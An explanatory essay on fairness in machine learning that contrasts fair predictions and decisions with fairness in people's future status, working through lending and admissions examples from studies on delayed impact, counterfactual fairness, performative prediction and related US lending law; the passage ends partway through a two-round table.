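# Fairness of people's future status versus fairness of a model's predictions

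## Predictions, decisions and status: what can be fair, and when

Banks, employers, universities and courts use statistical models to predict, for example, whether an applicant will repay a loan or a defendant will turn up for trial. The field of fairness in machine learning studies when such models put a social group at a disadvantage and how to correct them. In most of its tests, a researcher runs the model on a fixed set of records and compares the groups. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, call this static fairness. They contrast it with long-term fairness, for which a researcher also has to follow what happens to people once the model is in use. The researcher must then decide whether to compare the model's later predictions about these people or how they are actually doing at that time.

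### One borrower, two applications

Suppose Dana applies to a bank for a loan. Her features, X, are her income, her debts and her credit score of 640. A model that the bank trained on earlier borrowers uses these to estimate an 80% chance that she will repay, which is the prediction, Ŷ. The bank lends to anyone above 75%, so its decision is to give Dana the loan. She spends the money on a bookkeeping course, finds a better-paid job and repays on time, which raises her credit score to 660. Two years later she applies for a second loan, and the model uses her new score and salary to estimate an 88% chance that she will repay.

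A loan can pay for training that leads to a raise, or it can become a burdensome debt, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo point out in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026). If Dana had failed the course, she would have had the debt without the salary. A default might have lowered her score to 580, and she would have reapplied in a weaker position than if the bank had rejected her the first time.

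*Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness* (Zuo, Xie and colleagues, 2024) defines Y as a person's underlying status, which in lending means the ability to repay. Dana had some ability to repay when she first applied, regardless of the model's prediction, but the bank could not observe it directly. The 80% was an estimate of it, and her repayments were later evidence. (Such evidence exists only for people who get a loan, a problem researchers call selective labels.) By her second application, Dana has a future status, Y′, and the model makes a future prediction about her, Ŷ′. Her status and the prediction can change by different amounts. For example, if part of her new income comes from a side business that doesn't appear in her file, her status has risen by more than the prediction has.

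A prediction does not determine the decision either. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues note in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) that research on fairness usually reduces the lender's choice to granting or denying the loan, though a lender could also offer a longer term at a lower rate. Given the same 80% prediction, the bank might have offered Dana smaller instalments, which would have made default less likely in a bad year.

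A researcher can therefore compare women with men, or any two groups that differ in a sensitive attribute A, by average predictions, approval rates or the share of each group that is able to repay. She can make any of these comparisons again at the time of the second application. The results can differ. For example, the two groups may have become equally able to repay while the model still relies on old records and scores one of them lower, so future status is equal but future predictions are not. The bank may also approve equal shares of both groups in the second round even though a smaller share of one group could repay, which makes the decisions equal despite unequal status.

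Zuo and colleagues sort the research on downstream effects by whether it aims for fair predictions or a fair true status in the future. Their main example of work on fair future predictions is Hu and Zhang's *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2022). Hu and Zhang draw a causal graph of decisions and their effects over time, then look for the decision rule that serves the institution best within limits on short-term and long-term unfairness. Zuo and colleagues themselves pursue fair future status. The two approaches differ less than this suggests, since Hu and Zhang also count it as a negative effect when a bank's decision lowers someone's credit score in the long run. The complaint against Hu and Zhang is that their constraint limits the decisions people receive over time, but not how those people actually end up.

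### Equal approval rates and equal opportunity

Before any of this can be put to work, "fair" needs a definition. Two criteria for decisions recur throughout the literature. Demographic parity holds when groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates. Writing D = 1 for a granted loan, the condition is

P(D = 1 | A = 0) = P(D = 1 | A = 1).

Equal opportunity holds when people whose status is good receive favourable decisions at equal rates in every group:

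P(D = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(D = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced this second condition. In lending it means that people who would pay back a loan have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. (Many papers write Ŷ where D stands here, because they treat a yes-or-no prediction as if it were already the decision.)

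The invented counts below illustrate the difference. Each group has 100 applicants, and 80 in Group 0 and 40 in Group 1 are able to repay.

| Lending rule | Group | Able to repay | Loans to people able to repay | Loans to people unable to repay | Approval rate, all applicants | Approval rate, people able to repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0 | 80 | 48 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
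| Demographic parity | 1 | 40 | 36 | 14 | 50% | 90% |
| Equal opportunity | 0 | 80 | 64 | 6 | 70% | 80% |
| Equal opportunity | 1 | 40 | 32 | 8 | 40% | 80% |

Under demographic parity the bank approves half of each group, and a reliable borrower in Group 0 is much less likely to get a loan than a reliable borrower in Group 1. Hardt and colleagues criticize the criterion for this. It allows the bank to pick qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates match. This can easily happen when the bank has little data on one of the groups. They add that demographic parity would forbid even a perfect predictor. A bank that knew everyone's status would lend to 80 people in Group 0 and 40 in Group 1, which violates demographic parity but satisfies equal opportunity.

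That argument assumes that status is a proper standard. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, doubt that it always is. In one of their examples, default rates differ between groups because prejudiced employers reject qualified people from one group, who then have no wages to repay their loans. The count of 40 in Group 1 may be accurate and still result from discrimination, but equal opportunity uses it without adjustment.

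Both criteria concern decisions, so a researcher would check them in the two approval columns. The column for ability to repay compares status, and its figures are 80 and 40 under either rule. Repeating that count after the loans end would compare future status.

### The same person in another group

Demographic parity and equal opportunity compare different people, while a causal definition compares Dana with who she would have been if she had belonged to another group. That comparison requires some formal tools.

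A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, that state how the variable's causes produce it. Some of the causes are missing from the data, and the model gives these unobserved variables a place of their own, usually under the letter U. Zuo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simplified law school. For each student the school knows gender A (coded 0 or 1), a grade-point average from before admission and a score on the LSAT, the American law-school entrance exam. It wants to predict the average grade in the first year. Behind all three results lies something that nobody measures, which one may think of as the student's knowledge, K:

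GPA = b₁ + w₁A + K

LSAT = b₂ + w₂A + K

First-year average = b₃ + w₃A + K

The b terms are baselines, and each w measures how much gender shifts the result for a student of given knowledge. Suppose a student has A = 0 and a GPA of 1 on some standardised scale. Calculating what her first-year average would have been with A = 1 takes three steps.

1. Infer the unobserved cause from what is known (the technical name is abduction). With A = 0, the first equation gives K = 1 − b₁.
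2. Change the group (action). Replace A = 0 by A = 1 and leave K alone, because it is the same student.
3. Recompute (prediction, a name that has nothing to do with the school's own model). The first-year average comes to b₃ + w₃ + 1 − b₁.

With the made-up values b₁ = 0.4, w₁ = 0.2, b₃ = 0.1 and w₃ = 0.3, her knowledge is 0.6 and her first-year average in her actual group is 0.7. In the other group, her first-year average would have been 1.0 and her GPA 1.2. A single grade determines K exactly here because the equations contain no other noise. In a more realistic model, the first step gives a probability distribution over K, so the counterfactual is also a distribution.

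Kusner and colleagues built their definition on this procedure. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for a person with features x in group a, the prediction has the same distribution as it would have had if that person had belonged to any other group b:

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←b) = y | X = x, A = a), for every value y.

The arrow marks the group substituted in step 2. At the law school, a prediction based on GPA is not counterfactually fair, because the same student would have had a GPA of 1.2 in the other group. A prediction based only on K is counterfactually fair, as is any function of variables that A does not influence, directly or through other variables.

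Deleting A from the inputs is not enough to make predictions fair, and may make them less fair. In another of their examples, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars, while members of one racial group like red cars for reasons unrelated to their driving. An insurer that sets prices by car colour overcharges that group, even though it never uses race.

The definition also applies to each person individually, rather than to a group's average. A model could treat half of a group far too harshly and the other half far too kindly, and the average would still look fair.

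This kind of fairness reduces accuracy. Kusner and colleagues tested several predictors of first-year average on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The predictor that used every feature, including race and sex, had a root mean squared error (a measure of typical error) of 0.873. Leaving out race and sex raised the error to 0.894, and a predictor built only on inferred knowledge reached 0.929. The loss is small, but how much fairer the predictions become depends on whether the structural equations are right, which data cannot fully settle. Infinitely many sets of these equations fit the same observations, even observations from experiments, so Kusner and colleagues recommend treating any such model as provisional.

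"Changing" a person's race or sex can be read as shorthand for a set of more specific changes, some of which people can make, such as swapping the names on job applications. This is one answer to readers who object to the idea of such a change.

Counterfactual fairness applies to a model's prediction at the time the model makes it. Zuo and colleagues apply the same requirement to a person's future status and call this lookahead counterfactual fairness.

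### How a model changes people

Dana was a different applicant the second time. Part of the change came from the loan, and part of it came from Dana.

The loan's part is the direct effect of a decision. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, put it into one line. Let ρ(x) be the probability that someone with credit score x repays. A loan then changes that person's score, on average, by

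Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)),

where c₊ is the rise after repayment and c₋ the (negative) change after default. In Dana's case repayment was worth 20 points and default would have cost 60. At an 80% chance of repaying, the loan was worth 4 points to her on average. For an applicant with a 60% chance, the same loan costs 12 points on average. Refusal changes nothing in this model. Liu and colleagues concede that a rejected application can dent a real credit score, but the dent is small next to that of a default.

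Sometimes an institution wants its predictions to change the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes school districts in the United States that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and spend extra resources on them. When the help works, the flagged students graduate and the predictions turn out to be wrong, as the districts hoped.

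People also change deliberately, because they know or guess what will improve their predictions. The study of this behavior is called strategic classification. Researchers usually assume that a person weighs the gain from a better prediction against the effort or money needed to change her features, and makes whichever change leaves her best off. Dana might game the model by moving a debt into her brother's name the week before she applies, which raises her prediction but not her status, meaning her ability to repay. Or she might take an evening course and earn more, which counts as improvement because it raises her status as well.

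Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, gave this distinction a causal form. They imagine a software company whose hiring model gives credit for contributions to open-source projects, and applicants who respond by contributing more. The applicants improve if contributing makes people better programmers, but their skill stays the same if good programmers simply tend to contribute. The company's records could look the same in both cases. For a whole population, Miller and colleagues subtract the average status before people respond from the average status afterwards. A model encourages improvement if the difference is above zero, and gaming otherwise.

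We cannot distinguish improvement from gaming by checking whether the model uses features that cause status. A test score does not cause knowledge, but a student may study to raise it and really learn something, which *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) uses as an example of improvement. The difference depends on whether the easiest way to raise the score involves gaining the knowledge.

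*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) models gaming and improvement together by assuming that a person who changes her features has the same chance of good status as people who already had those features. This causal assumption will not suit every feature. For example, borrowers with low card balances may repay because they are careful with money. If so, a careless borrower who clears her balance for a month would not become as likely to repay as they are.

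The two words also carry a moral judgment, and Miller and colleagues acknowledge that this judgment usually reflects the values of whoever operates the system. An applicant who games a bad model may be justified.

The direct effects of decisions and people's own adaptation both fall under performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the population it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the framework in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Their first example is a bank that estimates a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Predictions can also make themselves false, as when drivers hear that a road is clear and fill it. The framework maps each possible model to the distribution of features and status that results from using it, and scores the model by its error on that distribution. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe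 in their survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) that a model can then get a low error in two ways. A bank can learn to predict its customers better, or it can steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict, and the bank with the high interest rate may be doing the latter without meaning to. The error alone does not measure whether borrowers are better off or whether groups fare alike, so researchers have to measure fairness separately. Valdrighi and colleagues score each lending policy for both the lender's losses and fairness between groups, first on the applicants as they were before deployment and then on the applicants as the policy has changed them.

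## How predictions that are fair today can leave people unequal tomorrow

A bank can meet demographic parity or equal opportunity when it lends, yet one group may have fallen further behind by the time borrowers return. Some loans harm the people who receive them, which can widen a gap between groups. Treating everyone the same may leave an existing gap unchanged. The fairness measures can also mislead, because the bank's decisions change the outcomes used to calculate them, and a measure can get worse while the groups become more equal. Luck can also separate two groups that started out identical, and social connections can make the separation permanent.

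### Loans that harm the borrower

Liu and colleagues follow two groups through one round of lending. The bank picks a cut-off credit score for each group and lends to everyone above it. In their basic model the score holds all the available information about whether someone will repay, so a group's average score is a reasonable stand-in for its status. The change in that average is

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x),

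where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) is the expected change in score from a loan, as before. The sum runs over all scores. A positive result counts as improvement, zero as stagnation and a negative result as decline.

In their simulations, repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default removes 150. Someone with a chance ρ of repaying can therefore expect a change of

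75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150,

which is positive only if ρ is above 2/3. The bank has its own calculation to make. If it gains 1 when a borrower repays and loses 4 when she defaults, its expected profit is ρ − 4(1 − ρ) = 5ρ − 4, so it breaks even at ρ = 0.8.

| Chance of repaying | Borrower's expected change in score | Bank's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 75% | +18.75 | −0.25 |
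| 60% | −15 | −1 |
| 20% | −105 | −3 |

Above 0.8 the loan is good for both sides. Between 2/3 and 0.8 it helps the borrower and costs the bank money, so a bank that cares only about profit turns away people whom a loan would help. Below 2/3 both lose on average. (Of 100 borrowers with a 60% chance, 60 still repay and gain 75 points each, but the other 40 lose 150.)

The bank is the more cautious of the two because a default loses it the sum it lent, while a repayment earns it only the interest. Liu and colleagues assume this, which implies that a profit-maximising bank never lowers a group's average score. A fairness rule can make the bank lend to people it would otherwise refuse. Whether these people benefit depends on how far below its cutoff of 0.8 the bank has to lend.

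Suppose a bank has 900 applicants in Group 0 and 100 in Group 1. In Group 0, 540 people have a 90% chance of repaying, 180 have a 75% chance and 180 have a 20% chance. The corresponding numbers in Group 1 are 20, 20 and 60. The next table gives the most profitable way to lend under each rule, treating applicants who are refused as unchanged.

| Rule | Loans in Group 0 | Loans in Group 1 | Average change, Group 0 | Average change, Group 1 | Gap grows by |
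|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 540 | 20 | +31.50 | +10.50 | 21.00 |
| Demographic parity | 540 | 60 | +31.50 | −6.75 | 38.25 |
| Equal opportunity | 535 | 40 | +31.21 | +14.25 | 16.96 |

Most of the bank's profit comes from Group 0, where it wants to lend to 60% of applicants. Under demographic parity, it must also lend to 60% of Group 1. The first 40 of those borrowers gain on average, but the last 20 will probably default, and their losses outweigh the gains. Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates only among people who would repay, about 73% here, and the bank reaches that rate with 40 loans in Group 1.

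The gap grows under all three rules. Even when every loan helps the person who takes it, Group 0 pulls ahead because it has more people the bank is willing to lend to. Demographic parity is the only one of the three that leaves Group 1 worse off than before.

Liu and colleagues plot a group's average change in score against the share of the group that gets a loan, and call the result the outcome curve. For Group 1, the curve peaks at 14.25 with 40 loans and then drops by about one point with each further loan. From the 44th loan onward, the group does worse than it would under a bank that cared only about profit, which they call relative harm. From the 54th onward, the group's average score falls, which they call active harm.

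They prove that demographic parity causes active harm if the disadvantaged group is a small enough part of the population and lending to it at the other group's rate would lower its average score. Group size matters because the bank will accept bad loans in a small group to keep its good customers in a large one. If both groups in the example had been the same size, the most profitable equal rate would have been 40%, and demographic parity would have given Group 1 the best result it could get.

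Equal opportunity can cause active harm for the same reason, and it can also make the bank lend too little. Suppose a disadvantaged group has a few very safe borrowers and many who would almost certainly default. A bank that maximises profit already lends to nearly everyone in this group who would repay. If that share is larger than in the other group, equalising the shares can mean fewer loans for the disadvantaged group. Demographic parity never reduces lending to a group with the lower approval rate. Liu and colleagues found settings in which demographic parity does harm and equal opportunity helps, and others in which the reverse is true, so neither is safer in general.

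They also tested the rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with separate score distributions and default rates for Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score. Equal opportunity and plain profit-seeking had similar effects on that group, and neither lowered its average. When a default cost ten times as much as a repayment earned, none of the three rules lowered it. At that ratio, the bank breaks even only when a borrower has about a 91% chance of repaying, so it lends very cautiously, and a rule that makes it lend more can reach many people who would gain from a loan.

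The scores and default rates in this test are real, but Liu and colleagues chose the 75 and 150 points, and the 2/3 threshold depends on that choice. If being refused lowered an applicant's score by 15 points, for example, anyone with more than a 60% chance of repaying would be better off with a loan. So the simulation is good evidence that demographic parity could backfire in a realistic population, but only weak evidence of how often it does.

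Bias in the bank's information also affects whether a fairness rule helps or harms the disadvantaged group. If the bank underestimates the group's scores, it will refuse many people who would have repaid, so a fairness rule can do more good. Liu and colleagues prove that such underestimation lowers the group's approval rate, and conclude that it makes harm from the fairness criteria less likely. Anyone who thinks credit records understate what a group can repay therefore has less reason to worry that a fairness rule will lead to too many loans.

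### Equal treatment that leaves the gap in place

The same problem can arise for a single person under counterfactual fairness. Zuo and colleagues imagine an applicant who would repay a loan but would be unable to if she had belonged to another group. A counterfactually fair lender gives both versions of her the same chance of a loan. If both get one, the version who repays gains 75 points and the version who can't loses 150, using the point values above, so they end up 225 points further apart.

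A gap can also survive when nobody is harmed. In another of their examples, each person has two unobserved traits, U₁ and U₂, which we might think of as skill and diligence. Her observed feature X is equal to U₁, and her status is

Y = U₂ + X + A,

where A is 1 in one group and −1 in the other. Belonging to the first group is therefore worth 2 more to the same person. The model predicts Ŷ = U₁ + U₂. It ignores A and everything that A affects, so it is counterfactually fair. If the two groups are equally common, it also has the lowest squared error, since A averages out to zero.

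People then try to raise the predictions they receive. Zuo and colleagues assume that each trait rises by the prediction's gradient, which is how much the prediction increases per unit of that trait. Here the gradient is 1 for both traits.

Take someone with U₁ = 0.3 and U₂ = 0.1.

| | If A = 1 | If A = −1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction now | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Status now | 1.4 | −0.6 | 2 |
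| Prediction after the response | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Status after the response | 3.4 | 1.4 | 2 |

Both versions of the person have really improved by 2, so the gap between them is still 2. An auditor would find the model's predictions equal on both occasions, so even guaranteeing fair future predictions would not have closed the gap.

Zuo and colleagues then claim more generally (Theorem 4.1) that, under two assumptions, every counterfactually fair predictor violates lookahead counterfactual fairness, which requires a person's future status to have the same distribution whichever group she had belonged to. The first assumption is that her response depends only on her unobserved traits and her prediction, which they write as U′ = r(U, Ŷ). The second is that her present status would have had a different distribution if she had belonged to another group.

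In the proof, status is a function of traits and group, Y = f(U, A). Both versions of a person, one in group a and one in group b, get the same prediction, so they respond the same way and end up with the same new traits, U′. Their future statuses are f(U′, a) and f(U′, b). The premise is that f(U, a) and f(U, b) have different distributions, and the conclusion is that f(U′, a) and f(U′, b) do too. But the proof contains no justification for this last step. The premise covers only people's current traits, and group could affect status at those values but not at the new ones.

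For example, let everyone's U lie between 0 and 1, excluding 1, and let A be 0 or 1. Status equals A if U is below 1, and 0 otherwise. At present, the two versions of each person, with A = 0 and A = 1, therefore have statuses of 0 and 1. Now let the response raise U by 10, whatever the prediction. Everyone's U is then above 1, so their status is 0 in either group. The assumptions of the theorem hold, yet any counterfactually fair predictor leads to equal future status.

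The theorem therefore also requires that group membership still affects the distribution of status after people have responded. This condition could fail in practice. Suppose employers discriminate against one group only among applicants without a degree. A programme that got everyone through a degree would then remove the earnings gap, even if it treated both groups identically.

The condition holds in the models that researchers use most. If group membership adds a fixed amount to status, as in the example with two traits, and the predictor uses only the unobserved traits, the gap stays the same size. Zuo and colleagues saw this in their simulated linear data, where the average gap under a counterfactually fair predictor was 1.296 both before and after the response.

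In other models the gap can change size. Zuo and colleagues also simulated two non-linear cases, in which the counterfactually fair predictor narrowed the gap by 14.0% and 35.9%. In the first, status rises more and more slowly as the trait grows, so the same effort adds less for someone who is already ahead. Zuo and colleagues warn that the gap isn't guaranteed to narrow. For instance, if status is A times U, with A equal to 1 or 2, then raising U from 1 to 2 changes the two statuses from 1 and 2 to 2 and 4, which doubles the gap.

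### Decisions that change the measure

In the cases so far, predictions kept satisfying the fairness measures while people's status changed, but a model can also stop satisfying those measures once it is in use. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) point out in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* that many fairness measures compare predictions with outcomes, and that outcomes depend partly on decisions. By influencing decisions, a model can therefore cause itself to fail a fairness test that it passed during training.

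To isolate this effect, they keep the population exactly the same. Nobody's features change, and neither does anyone's outcome under a given decision. Only the lenders' choices are different once they have the model. Among people with the same characteristics, the share with a good outcome is

(1 − π)μ₀ + πμ₁,

where π is the share who get a loan, μ₀ is the share who would do well without one and μ₁ is the share who would do well with one. If the model leads lenders to change π, the outcomes change, and so do error rates and any other measure that uses outcomes. Demographic parity is an exception when a researcher applies it to the predictions themselves, because it makes no use of outcomes.

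The example is about loans and home ownership. In Group 0, 80% of applicants have a high income, compared with 60% in Group 1. Without a loan, 30% of low-income applicants and 80% of high-income applicants become homeowners. A loan multiplies the odds of becoming a homeowner by ten, which raises these shares to about 81% and 98%. Before lenders use the model, they approve 30% of low-income and 80% of high-income applicants in both groups.

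The model predicts home ownership from income alone, so it predicts that high earners will own homes and low earners will not. At first it satisfies equality of predictive values, because each kind of prediction comes true equally often in both groups. Mishler and Dalmasso then suppose that loan officers, as a form of affirmative action, approve more of the Group 1 applicants who were predicted not to own homes. They try a range of increases, and on their figures an approval rate of 78% gives the following result.

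| | Group 0 | Group 1 before | Group 1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income applicants who get a loan | 30% | 30% | 78% |
| "No" predictions that come true | 55% | 55% | 30% |
| All applicants who become homeowners | 84% | 75% | 84% |

The groups are now equally likely to own a home, but the model fails the test it used to pass, by 25 percentage points. Its "no" predictions for Group 1 are wrong more often because the extra loans helped more people in that group own homes.

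Suppose the lenders had given the extra loans to Group 0's low-income applicants instead. The difference in predictive values would again be 25 points, but the gap in home ownership would have grown from about 10 points to nearly 15. An auditor who looked only at the size of the difference in predictive values could not tell the policy that removed the inequality from the one that worsened it.

Mishler and Dalmasso also consider a model that predicts home ownership from a random number. Because the number is unrelated to the applicants, the model's error rates are equal in both groups at first. When lenders start approving more of the Group 1 applicants for whom it predicted "yes", more of those applicants buy homes. The model becomes more accurate for Group 1 than for Group 0, so its error rates are no longer equal, even though it still contains no information about the applicants.

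Their solution is to compare predictions with what would have happened under one fixed decision, such as refusing the loan. (These counterfactuals change the decision, while those in counterfactual fairness change the person's group.) In the home-ownership example, 70% of low-income applicants in either group would not have become homeowners without a loan, and no lending policy alters that figure. This makes the measure stable, but researchers have to estimate what borrowers would have done without their loans, because nobody observes it. The measure would also be the same whether home ownership in Group 1 was 75% or 84%. Researchers can use it to show that the predictions are still fair by the original standard, but to find out whether the groups have become equal, they still have to compare actual home-ownership rates.

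### Luck and social connections

In all of these examples, the groups differ from the start. In *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2025) instead start with two identical groups and ask whether fair selection keeps them identical.

In their model, each generation competes for places at a college that has room for less than half of the population. Everyone is either a high type, who is likely to succeed, or a low type. The college can tell the types apart perfectly and admits high types first. If there are too few places for all the high types, they have the same chance of admission in either group. If places are left over, the same is true of low types. The college therefore satisfies equal opportunity in every generation. Pokharel and colleagues prove that no other non-random rule puts merit first, fills every place and treats equally qualified people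 in the two groups alike.

A person who attends college becomes or remains a high type with probability p. A rejected high type is much less likely to remain one, and a rejected low type stays low. The next generation starts with the resulting mix of types.

On average, the groups converge. With places for 30% of the population and p = 0.9, both settle at 27% high types, even if one group started at 10% and the other at 70%. Actual generations vary around this average because the number of students who succeed depends partly on chance. A lucky generation puts one group ahead, the lead fades, and later a new lead appears. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that reaching equality once is not enough, since chance will keep disturbing it.

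The size of these swings depends mainly on group size. When the college has places for 10% of the population and each group has about ten members, a run of luck can leave one group with all the high types. With about 100 members in each group, the largest gap over 100 generations still averaged about half the maximum possible. In very large groups, the swings almost disappear.

How long a gap lasts depends on how much college helps. If the college has places for 30% of people and the groups are close to the point where they settle, the expected gap in the model shrinks by about 14% per generation when p = 0.9, but by only 1.4% when p = 0.99. Halving the gap would take about five generations in the first case and about 48 in the second. A college that almost guarantees success therefore preserves whatever advantage a group already has, including any that comes from past discrimination.

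Pokharel and colleagues then add one advantage for the group that is ahead. Its members who don't get into college have a slightly better chance of being high types in the next round, for example because successful people hire from their own group. Luck decides which group gets ahead at first, but the advantage then sustains its lead. The groups can no longer settle at equal shares, because the extra chance would make them unequal again.

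A network advantage of 15 percentage points is enough to exclude the trailing group completely, with the same 30% of places and p = 0.9, if rejected high types have no other chance. In the long run, the trailing group has no high types and gets no places, while 60% of the leading group are high types and fill the college. Smaller advantages produce smaller permanent gaps. The theorem doesn't guarantee a gap of any particular size when the advantage is very small, and Pokharel and colleagues rely on numerical solutions of the equations.

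The model is very simple, so they also simulated one in which ability varies continuously and parents pass it on imperfectly. Two identical groups of 500 people competed for places over 500 generations. Without a network advantage, each group ended up with about half of the places. A network advantage averaging only 0.06 gave the leading group about 60% of them. By comparison, college raised a student's ability by 1.0 on average. When the network advantage averaged 0.24 or more, the leading group's share was often over 70%.

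Luck alone should matter most where few people compete, such as for promotions within a firm or a fellowship with a handful of winners. University admissions usually involve enough people for luck to average out. A large population gives less protection against the network effect, which a small lead is enough to start. In the simulations, adding college places reduced the leading group's advantage but did not remove it.

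## The case for keeping predictions and decisions fair, now and in the future

A bank could accept all of these results and still maintain that it owes applicants fair treatment but doesn't have to make their lives equal. It chooses who gets a loan and on what terms, but it doesn't control who gets a raise, who falls ill or whose parents can cover a missed instalment. Any of these may affect a person's ability to repay more than the loan does. On this view, we should hold institutions responsible for their predictions and decisions because those are what they control.

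### Audits and the law

Fairness in decisions is also easier to check than fairness in people's future status. An auditor who knows the applicants' groups can compare approval rates using the bank's existing records. To learn whether the groups ended up equally able to repay, she would have to follow people for years, including those the bank refused, and separate the effect of the bank's decisions from that of employers, landlords and other lenders. Equal opportunity is harder to audit than approval rates, though, because the bank never learns which refused applicants would have repaid.

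American lending law also concerns decisions. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop discrimination by sex and marital status, and in 1976 extended it to race, religion, age and other grounds. Its central section, the U.S. Code's *Scope of prohibition*, forbids creditors to discriminate in "any aspect of a credit transaction" and requires them to give specific reasons when they deny credit. The CFPB, the federal consumer bureau that writes the regulations under the Act, explains in its commentary that the ban covers the criteria for judging creditworthiness and the treatment of customers who fall behind. A bank's duties therefore continue after it approves a loan, but they concern its own conduct, so it does not break the Act merely because one group of borrowers prospers less than another.

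Lawyers disagree about how far a lender must answer for the effects of a rule that looks neutral. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a rule can be illegal because it excludes one group more than another, even if nobody intended this. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed this doctrine from its Equal Credit Opportunity Act regulations from July 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) describes the change and warns that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the Act. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers have sued to overturn the change, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation that represents them. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact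 rule. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that mortgage lenders have asked a federal court to strike it down because they say it pushes them towards race-conscious choices.

Even disparate impact law concerns who gets credit and on what terms. A plaintiff would compare approvals or interest rates, not the borrowers' finances five years later. This is good evidence that courts and regulators can enforce fairness in decisions, but weaker evidence that lenders owe people nothing more, since a legislature could write a different law.

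### Fair predictions and just allocations

Some of the disagreement may come from applying one standard to both predictions and decisions. In *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, Kuppler and colleagues (2022) propose that fairness should apply to predictions and justice to the rule that turns predictions into decisions. They call a prediction algorithm fair if its errors are unrelated to any characteristic of the people it assesses, whether or not the institution has recorded it. An algorithm that systematically underestimated left-handed people would therefore be unfair, even though no law protects them.

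An auditor can test part of this by checking how much of the variation in errors the recorded features explain. If they explain a lot, the algorithm is unfair, but it may still be unfair if they explain little, because the errors could depend on something nobody recorded.

Fair predictions do not determine how they should be used. In one of Kuppler and colleagues' examples, a university department predicts how often other researchers will cite each person's work. It could interview the 10% of job candidates with the highest predicted citation counts, on the principle that they deserve it. It could also offer career support to the 10% of its staff with the lowest predicted counts, because they need it most. Both decisions use the same kind of prediction, so making it less accurate would help neither.

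Kuppler and colleagues add equality and efficiency to desert and need. Suppose an institution can help two of three people, who start with outcomes of 2, 4 and 1 and would gain 2, 3 and 4 if helped. Helping the first and third leaves the three at 4, 4 and 5, which is nearly equal. Helping the second and third leaves them at 2, 7 and 5. The total is higher, but the outcomes are much less equal. The institution can't determine which choice is better by measuring prediction error.

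This is a good argument against distorting predictions to get a preferred distribution. If a bank wants to lend more to Group 1, it can change its lending rule and defend the change openly. But the argument does not show that the bank should ignore future status when it sets the rule. Kuppler and colleagues include equality of outcomes among the principles that a just decision might follow. They warn that an institution would then have to choose which outcome counts, estimate how much its help would change that outcome for each person, and decide how to measure inequality. They also expect people to take less care if they can count on compensation for bad choices. A defender of fair decisions still has to argue that equal treatment is the better principle for a bank.

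Keeping predictions fair also takes continuing work. Kuppler and colleagues point out that if employers stopped discriminating against women, an employment agency's model trained on earlier records would keep underestimating women until the agency retrained it.

### Limiting the gap in later decisions

Hu and Zhang extend fairness in decisions to a chosen later round, T. They want to know how much a person's group will affect her chance of a favourable decision in that round, after the bank's earlier decisions have changed her finances. The calculation has four steps.

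1. Draw a time-lagged causal graph, which has a separate copy of each changing variable for every round. Arrows run from group to the first round's features, from group and features to that round's decision, and from features and decision to the next round's features.
2. Choose the paths along which the influence of group counts as discrimination. A bank may leave out features that it can justify using and that its own decisions never alter. It has to include credit scores, for example, because lending changes them.
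3. Replace the graph's rule for making decisions with the bank's model. This is a soft intervention, because it changes how the decision depends on other variables. A hard intervention fixes a variable at one value, as the next step does with group.
4. Set the group to 0 and then to 1 along the chosen paths, follow the effects through every round, and compare the chances of a favourable decision in round T.

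With π for the chosen paths and θ for the model's parameters, the long-term gap is

P(D_T(A←0 along π, θ) = 1) − P(D_T(A←1 along π, θ) = 1).

An invented example with two rounds shows what the measure detects. A person's finances are either strong or weak, and we treat this as both her feature and her status. In Group 0, 80% start strong, compared with 40% in Group 1. The model never uses group membership, and it approves 90% of strong applicants and 30% of weak ones. A strong borrower has a 90% chance of being strong in the next round, while a weak borrower has a 60% chance. People who are refused keep the same status.

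| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong finances, round 1 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 40.0 points |
| Approved, round 1 | 78.0% | 54.0% | 24.0 points |
| Strong finances, round 2 | 76.4% | 47.2% | 29.2 points |
| Approved, round 2 | 75.8% | 58.3% | 17.5 points |

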